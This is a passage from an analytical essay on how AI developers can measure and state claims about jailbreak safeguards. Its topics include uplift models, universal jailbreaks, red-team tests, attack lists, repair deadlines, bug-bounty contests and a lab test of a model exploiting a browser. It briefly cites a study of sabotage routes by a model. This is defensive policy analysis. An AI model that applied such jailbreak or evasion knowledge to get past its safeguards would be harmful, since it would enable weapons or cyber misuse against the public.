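For the safeguarded assistant, for example, the expected number of successes is 16 × 0.002 + 4 × 0.015 = 0.092. The safeguards reduce the uplift from about one extra success every three years to one every 28 years. If each success killed 1,000 people, the safeguards would save 268 lives a year on average. A universal jailbreak that removed the evasion time would cancel the whole benefit.

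The safeguards reduce uplift by 88% whether there are 20 attempts a year or 100, and whether a success kills ten people or 10,000. The model is therefore more reliable for comparing safeguards than for calculating total harm. But Clymer and colleagues want to show that risk is below a fixed threshold, and that depends as much on the number of attempts and the harm per success as on the safeguards.

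Field records would be of little use for checking the result. At 0.36 successes a year, there is a 34% chance of none in three years, compared with 76% at 0.092 a year, so three years without a success would be only weak evidence that the safeguards work. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.092 would take about 33 years without a success, if nothing else changed in that time.

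### Which assumptions matter most

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing figures that overstate the risk. How far the figures must overstate it depends on the assumption.

The evasion time in the example assumes that attackers must keep finding new jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak takes effort to find only once, unless the developer repairs the weakness or bans the account. The UK AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to find one that got GPT-5.5 to help with cyberattacks. A novice who took ten times as long to find one for his own purpose would lose about eight working days and still have most of a 30-day attempt left. The figure of 0.036 is therefore plausible only if the developer keeps finding and repairing jailbreaks, which is why the same safety case sets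 a deadline for responding to new ones.

An average evasion time can also hide large differences between attackers. Suppose a quarter of novices find a working jailbreak immediately and the rest give up on the assistant. The uplift is then a quarter of 0.304, or 0.076, about twice the figure in the example.

The model treats attempts as independent, although people share jailbreaks. Sharing affects how successes are spread over time, but it doesn't by itself make the expected number of successes wrong, because averages add up whether or not events are independent. An average uplift of 0.076 could also mean that every novice has a universal jailbreak one year in four and nobody has one in the other years. A developer who measured the risk in one of the other years would report no uplift.

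The fixed number of attempts is harder to defend. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute expects new evasion methods to appear after a model's release and more people to try them. The calculation accounts for new methods by updating the evasion time, but it keeps the number of attempts, *a*, the same even if a widely known jailbreak makes an attack look easier. If attempts doubled to 40 a year as a result, expected successes would be 0.72 and uplift would be 0.664 instead of 0.304. The National Research Council's objection applies here too, because the calculation treats the number of people who decide to attack as fixed.

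The model also assumes that novices send the assistant the same requests, in the same order, as they would if it had no safeguards. Sensible attackers would do the easy parts of the work without the assistant and evade the safeguards only for the few questions they couldn't answer otherwise. The safeguards would then slow them down less than the model predicts. The formula could also give a negative uplift if evasion took so long that using the assistant was worse than working without it, but real attackers would stop using the assistant at that point.

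Restricting the risk model to novices can leave out much of the danger. Suppose one skilled group makes an attempt each year, with a 10% chance of success on its own and 15% with the assistant, because the group can easily evade the safeguards. That single attempt adds 0.05 to the uplift, more than all 20 novices together. The safety case deals with this by claiming that the assistant can add significant risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. That claim is based on expert judgement of the assistant's capabilities, and it becomes harder to support as AI models become more useful to experts.

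The route to harm must also be slow. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do serious damage, and they leave fast attacks as an open problem. The developer has time to notice and repair a jailbreak if an attacker needs months of questions to build a weapon, but not if a computer attack takes an afternoon. The model therefore suits some biological threats better than many cyberattacks.

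If a developer triples its estimates of the number of attempts, the success rates and the harm to allow for uncertainty, the estimated risk becomes 27 times as large. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. They call their own model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution when a decision depends on its details.

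### Probability as a degree of belief

Figures such as 20 attempts a year or a 0.2% success rate for novices express how strongly somebody believes something, given what they know. Nobody has counted the attempts or watched enough novices to measure the success rate. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance of happening should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if it happens. Two experts with different information can give different probabilities without either making a mistake.

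Degrees of belief can be compared with what happens, so they are not arbitrary. If it rains on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, those probabilities are well calibrated. Checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes. An expert who estimates 0.036 extra successes a year for a kind of attack that has never happened may wait decades for the first result. A good record on more ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that the expert can answer this one.

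Brown and Cox object to defenders relying on experts' probabilities for what an attacker will do, because the attacker will act on information that the experts lack. They see little wrong in principle with one person assigning a probability to every event and acting on it. They are also pessimistic about experts, and cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which, on their account, expert forecasts of political events were slightly less useful than random guesses.

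Experts are often unsure of their own figures, and the 2006 bioterrorism assessment asked them for a range of possible probabilities at each step. The National Research Council's committee considered this unnecessary because the averages would have given the same result. That is true for the expected harm from a single attack. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that each attempt has a 1% or a 9% chance of success. For one attempt, this is the same as a 5% chance, and 20 attempts would produce one expected success either way. But the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 52%, not the 64% that a fixed 5% would give, because if the chance is low for one attempt, it is low for all of them. An expert's doubt therefore matters when it concerns something that all the attackers have in common, such as whether a safeguard has a serious flaw.

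### Confidence in the argument

A developer can claim that uplift is below 0.04 successes a year and still be unsure that the claim is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a weather forecast to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. A forecaster says that tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% is the confidence in the forecast, not part of the forecast. A forecaster can also be 95% confident in a claim that contains a probability.

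A stronger safety claim can deserve less confidence. A developer who claims that a model poses no cyber risk at all will find it hard to justify much confidence in that claim. A weaker claim, such as a 1% limit on the chance of damage above a stated amount, may deserve more.

Barrett and colleagues applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to part of a safety case, which argued that a model was not capable enough to help with cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the whole requires

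0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

confidence in each component. A second method, which adds up the doubts, gives almost the same figure because it divides the 5% of permitted doubt into seven parts. Barrett and colleagues thought such high confidence would be very difficult to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

Clymer and colleagues' safety case rests on 11 lowest-level claims, such as that the red team is more skilled than the novices and that the test requests are representative. If the claims were independent, 95% confidence in each would justify only 57% confidence in the whole argument. This may be too pessimistic, because a claim can be false without pushing the risk above the threshold, and the developer deliberately overstates some figures. Separate arguments for the same claim could also raise confidence, but only if they don't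 share a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues propose producing the confidence figures with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, compare reasons and revise them. They use language models in place of the experts, so others can repeat the process and examine the reasoning. A repeatable estimate can still be wrong, since the models' estimates may all rest on the same wrong assumption every time. Barrett and colleagues also want people from outside the company to look for flaws in the argument. They found that trying to put numbers on confidence can improve a safety case even when the numbers are hard to justify.

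Doubt about the argument can contribute as much risk as the argument admits. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in the uplift estimate of 0.036, and believes that if the argument is wrong, the safeguards do nothing and uplift is 0.304. The overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.036 + 0.1 × 0.304 ≈ 0.063,

and almost half of it comes from the 10% chance that the argument is wrong. Even if the developer improved the safeguards until the estimated uplift was zero, the overall figure would fall only to about 0.03. To lower it further, the developer would need better evidence that the argument is right, or a way to limit the harm if it is wrong.

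## Claims that can replace a failure rate

Companies that release AI models have to say whether their safeguards are good enough, but they cannot measure how often future attackers will succeed. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly give qualitative answers. They name a harm, and sometimes the people who should be unable to cause it, but don't specify an acceptable probability of failure.

### Current claims

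Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what developers should show once their models have certain dangerous abilities. If a model can give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, its developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

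The standard is stricter for more dangerous capabilities. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, even a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. If a model could automate AI research, the argument should also cover teams backed by the most powerful states. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. For new weapons, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of request. It has described the standard behind its current protections as mainly about attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise", so the plan is not a claim that the protections would stop a well-funded team.

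In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes GPT-6 Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Astra is the first model the company considers able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Its safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using it to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to attack well-protected targets from start to finish. This standard describes the harm fairly precisely, but it doesn't specify which malicious actors it covers or how long they may keep trying.

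Google DeepMind sorts dangerous abilities into Critical Capability Levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that such levels could be AI's counterpart to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. The resemblance is loose, because a safety integrity level limits how often a protection may fail, while a capability level describes how dangerous a model could be without protection.

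The UK AI Security Institute's principles for evaluating safeguards describe a five-step procedure, which Clymer and colleagues follow in their safety case. They name the attacker and the route to harm, describe the safeguards, test them before and after release, and argue that the results are good enough. The procedure does not specify how good the results must be.

Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harm. They may give these estimates as numbers or as ratings such as "moderate", and they choose their own criteria for how much risk to accept.

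### What the percentages measure

Developers publish test results as percentages. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% is a share of the requests that OpenAI chose for the test, not the chance that Astra will withstand an attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one such set of fixed prompts, generated by attack programs to get past GPT models. Testing with prompts that got past an old model can make its successor look like a bigger improvement than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, independently. A tester who collects only prompts that got past the old model will see the new one refuse 90% of them, even though the two models are equally resistant. To check whether Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it was trained on, OpenAI took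 half the prompts from an attack program not used in its training.

The same card also reports how often the model resists attack as the number of attempts grows. The attack programs in this test adapt their approach after each answer, and the model succeeds only if it gives no dangerous help in any of *n* attempts. This resembles the 1993 proposal to measure the chance that a system survives a given effort, with attempts as the unit of effort. The result applies only to those attack programs and to the model without the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products, which OpenAI switched off for the test.

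Clymer and colleagues use probability to estimate expected harm, which the developer promises to keep below a threshold, such as a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year. Before estimating any risk, the developer has to translate the verbal risk levels in its safety framework into numbers. Experts then judge how often attempts at misuse would succeed, and these judgements supply the probabilities for the estimate.

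Published ratings still use words instead of numbers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its new Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across all the models it had released. In the August report, Anthropic raised one of its estimates of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic describes the help its Sonnet 5 model gives unskilled weapon makers as "limited". Readers cannot tell from these words whether the company means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

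### Five forms of claim

Developers could make claims more specific than "low" without promising a failure rate. The table lists five kinds of claim, with the evidence for and against each.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers of a stated class cannot break the safeguard within stated limits | People at least as capable as that class try and fail | One member of the class succeeds |
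| Breaking the safeguard costs at least a stated amount | Timed or priced attempts to break it | Somebody breaks it for less |
| The safeguard resists every attack on a published list | The developer or an outsider runs the whole list | A listed attack works |
| The developer finds and repairs weaknesses before they cause serious harm | Continuous testing and a record of repair times | A missed deadline, or serious harm before the deadline |
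| Expected harm stays below a stated level | Estimates of the number of attempts, their success and the damage | Better estimates that exceed the level, or far more harm than predicted |

### A named class of attackers

The people who test this claim should be at least as capable as the attackers it covers. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers who are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for and have at least equal resources. The developer pays them large sums if they succeed and makes sure they have no incentive to fail, such as owning shares in the company.

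A claim about one class of attackers can mislead because attackers use each other's jailbreaks. A novice who downloads an expert's jailbreak can do what the expert can, so the description of the class should include what its members can find or buy. Clymer and colleagues let their red team search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market with a novice's budget. If the red team couldn't do this, a developer could truthfully report that no novice had invented a jailbreak even while many were using one.

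The description must also cover who has access to the model. Anthropic first released models with filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reports that those filters did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026. A claim about members of the public could have been true throughout those 11 months without covering the contractors.

### A minimum cost to break

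A claim that a safeguard costs at least a certain amount to break is useful because a reader can compare that amount with an attacker's budget. A safeguard that costs $10,000 to break would probably deter a curious student but not a group with a million dollars. Evidence for the claim can come from timing experts as they attack the safeguard and from measuring what automated attacks cost. A single cheaper attack refutes it.

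The figure depends on who searched for jailbreaks and how, as the leaderboard results showed. A developer should also report the effort needed to find a jailbreak separately from the effort needed to copy one, as smartcard evaluators do, and say how soon it would notice and block a copied attack.

Making one model's safeguards costly to break may not prevent much harm if attackers can switch to another model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI expects that people will try several other models if one refuses their request, so it argues that security depends greatly on the least secure of the powerful models they can access. A developer can truthfully report that its safeguards became ten times more expensive to break in a year, even if misuse got no harder for attackers because a rival released a model with weak safeguards.

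### A list of known attacks

FAR.AI's *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, published alongside its leaderboard, sets out attacks that a leading model should withstand. Version 1.0 contains popular jailbreak techniques and systematic ways of combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers already defend against in their products, so a company that fails cannot easily argue that defending against them is impossible.

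Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it. If a listed attack works, anyone who knows the attack can use it. If none works, an attacker has to find another one, and the test provides little information about how hard that would be. FAR.AI itself says that passing does not certify a model as secure.

Developers may also train their models to refuse the attacks on a published list without making them more resistant to others. Testing combinations of techniques makes this harder, because even a short list has a very large number of possible combinations. A developer can also add new attacks, as OpenAI did for Astra. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common way to rate jailbreaks, which could help outsiders judge how serious a new one is.

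The standard is also relative, because it includes only defences that somebody already uses. It would require very little if every developer's safeguards were weak. FAR.AI plans to raise it as attacks and defences improve, so a company that claims to pass should say which version it passed.

### A deadline for repairs

A developer can also accept that somebody will eventually break its safeguards and promise to respond in time. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer keeps paying people to look for jailbreaks after release. If the results suggest that risk will rise above the threshold, the developer has one month to reduce it by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the model. The claim holds only while the testing continues and the developer meets its deadlines.

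Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, as a placeholder for the time a developer expects to need. To check whether it was short enough, they simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because novices still needed a long time to complete an attack.

The month begins when the developer notices the problem, not when the jailbreak appears, so in the simulated case the developer would have at most two months to notice. If attackers first shared the jailbreak privately for ten weeks, a one-month repair would come too late even though it met the deadline. The three-month estimate also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to attack. If it did, the risk would probably pass the threshold sooner.

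Evidence for this claim is easier to collect than evidence about attackers, because the developer controls much of the process. It can record when each jailbreak arrived, when staff confirmed it and when the repair took effect. It can also give staff a secret test jailbreak and see how long they take to respond. But even a good record covers only the jailbreaks the developer learned about. The claim also doesn't work for open-weight models.

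### A limit on expected harm

Most people want to know how much damage the model is likely to cause, and only a claim about expected harm addresses that directly. The uplift calculation in the previous section is one way to estimate expected harm.

It is also the hardest claim to refute. Years without an attack are weak evidence that the estimate is right, and a single disaster wouldn't prove it wrong, because it could be bad luck. An average can also hide how bad the worst case is. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths and a certainty of 1,000 deaths have the same expected harm, but a government might reasonably make very different sacrifices to prevent them.

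The result can also depend heavily on the scenario the developer compares its model against. Suppose ten companies each sell a model that gives the same dangerous help. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, because attackers would use one of the other nine. But the ten models together may have greatly increased the danger.

A fixed comparison prevents rivals' later releases from making a new model look harmless. When Anthropic defines the ability to help design new weapons, it asks what a team could do with the model that would otherwise require a scarce expert. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic still cites other companies' behaviour as a reason not to commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers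 with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Rewriting a one-in-a-million claim

A developer might say that "the safeguard fails on fewer than one harmful request in a million". This leaves out who sent the requests, whether they were trying to get past the safeguard, and what they could do with the answers. A more useful claim might read:

> Until 31 March 2027, at most one in ten people with a science degree, less than $30,000 and no inside help could find a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 100 hours, working alone and using ordinary accounts that we can ban. To count, the jailbreak must get the model to answer at least three-quarters of 72 fixed questions about as accurately as the same model does without safeguards. In our test, 30 such people each tried for 100 hours and none succeeded. The claim ends early if a working jailbreak becomes available to such people,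 or if we weaken the safeguards or release a new model.

The details are invented, but they illustrate what a reader needs to know. The claim still contains a probability, the 95% upper limit that the 3/*n* rule gives for 30 failed attempts. This limit holds only if the testers are a fair sample of such people.

The test would take up to 3,000 hours of work, which a large company could manage. Lowering the limit from one in ten to one in a hundred would take 300 people and 30,000 hours. A limit of one in a million would take about three million people, which is one reason to ask for a larger amount of effort instead of a smaller probability.

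Current evidence can fill some parts of the claim better than others:

| Part | In the rewritten claim | What current evidence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Science graduate with less than $30,000 | Clear definitions, but mostly tests by experts and programs |
| Access | Ordinary accounts that the developer can ban | Named products in some tests, though developers often exempt testers from bans |
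| Effort | 100 hours | Hours for experts and prices for programs, with little on novices |
| Harm | Accurate answers to most of 72 questions | Scores on sets of questions, with much less on what a novice could do with the answers |
| Test | 30 people who work separately | Usually one team or one program for each version of a model |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if conditions change | Dates for some tests, but rarely a date when the conclusion lapses |

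The rules of a prize competition can define the access, the task and the dates for a claim about safeguards. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer five questions on biological safety from a new chat without triggering moderation. The contest covered only the version of GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, and testing ran from 28 April to 27 July. If nobody won, OpenAI would still need to know how many people tried and how long each of them worked before it could claim that the safeguards withstood a given amount of effort.

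Anthropic also dates its evidence. Its August 2026 Risk Report, published on 14 August, covers risks up to 15 July. Readers can tell from a coverage date which events the assessment leaves out, but not how long they can rely on its conclusions.

It is also unclear whether any current safeguard could meet the 100-hour standard. An expert developed the UK AI Security Institute's 7-hour biological jailbreak. A novice would need longer to invent a method, but nobody can infer from that result how much longer. The expert's method would also refute the claim if it leaked before the developer blocked it.

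### The case for keeping numbers

Regulators have to treat companies alike, which is difficult if one developer promises a "strong argument" and another says it has "sufficiently" minimised risk. Anthropic wants to let developers choose how they argue for safety, but acknowledges that people may disagree greatly about what counts as a good assessment. It would prefer that outside bodies decide which arguments are adequate. Those bodies would still need some standard, and a numerical one is harder to relax unnoticed.

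Safety engineers also object to abandoning their methods too quickly. Feakins and two co-authors at the University of York argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice behind it. Developers tend to test a finished model and argue that it is safe because they found nothing seriously wrong.

Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They want AI developers to identify hazards before training begins, reduce each one at every stage, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

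This advice is useful against attackers too. If a developer removes information about weapons from the training data, a jailbreak may have less to extract. British safety law also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard that doesn't depend on a failure rate. A company may stop reducing a risk once further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. FAR.AI says every weakness it found already has a defence in use elsewhere, so a developer that left one unfixed would struggle to meet this standard.

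But Feakins and colleagues defend structured argument more than failure rates. They accept qualitative arguments, and concede that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may work poorly for advanced AI. They also note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. Their sample safety case leaves blanks for test results, including the hours of manual red teaming before a jailbreak, so even a safety engineer's template uses a measure of effort as evidence about jailbreaks.

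Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, avoids the term "safety case" for the company's own assessments. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) explains that in many other fields the term implies rigorous methods grounded in decades of frequency statistics. AI safety does not have these yet, so Anthropic chose the weaker term "risk report". Bowman hopes the field will reach that level.

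His report was about sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4, not misuse by people. The team described nine routes to catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. The work took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. It showed which protections mattered most and identified an untracked problem with file permissions that affected two or three of the routes. A structured argument can therefore improve safety even if it doesn't produce a reliable number.

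Bowman's reason applies even more strongly to misuse, because attackers change their methods in response to the defences. Regulators can still set numerical requirements for things someone can check, such as hours of testing, the number of testers or the days allowed for a repair. A legal limit on expected deaths would be harder to enforce, because a company could meet it by choosing more optimistic experts.

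### When a few requests are enough

Most of these claims work best if an attacker needs a lot of help. When Anthropic introduced its current biological safeguards, it expected the people it was worried about to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Each query gives the developer another chance to refuse, notice a pattern or ban the account.

Suppose an attacker needs 20 attempts to get each useful answer, and the developer has a 2% chance of catching him on each attempt. If he needs 40 answers, he must make 800 attempts, and his chance of never being caught is about one in ten million. If he needs only one answer, he has a 67% chance of getting it before he is caught.

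A short attack weakens these claims. A repair deadline doesn't help if the harm occurs before the developer notices the attack. Limits on an attacker's money and time exclude fewer people when an attack needs little of either. Tests for universal jailbreaks can also fail to detect a dangerous technique, because one that works on only 4 of 72 questions is enough for someone who needs one of those four answers. A claim about known attacks still holds, but it does not cover new ones.

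Estimates of expected harm become less reliable too. The uplift model counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, but a quick attack might attract many people who would never spend that long. Experts would have little basis for estimating how many.

More capable models may make this situation more common, because one request can start a long piece of work. In a supervised laboratory test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and standard tools, and asked it to break into the browser. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Someone who got the same help through a jailbreak would need very few requests. Monitoring would have 41 hours to stop the work, but a one-month repair deadline would be far too slow.

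For such harms, a developer can make a claim about who has access to the dangerous capability. OpenAI, for example, is initially limiting Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Evidence for this kind of claim would include identity checks, account records and attempts by outsiders to get in. A stolen account, a dishonest tester or a jailbreak of the public version could refute it.
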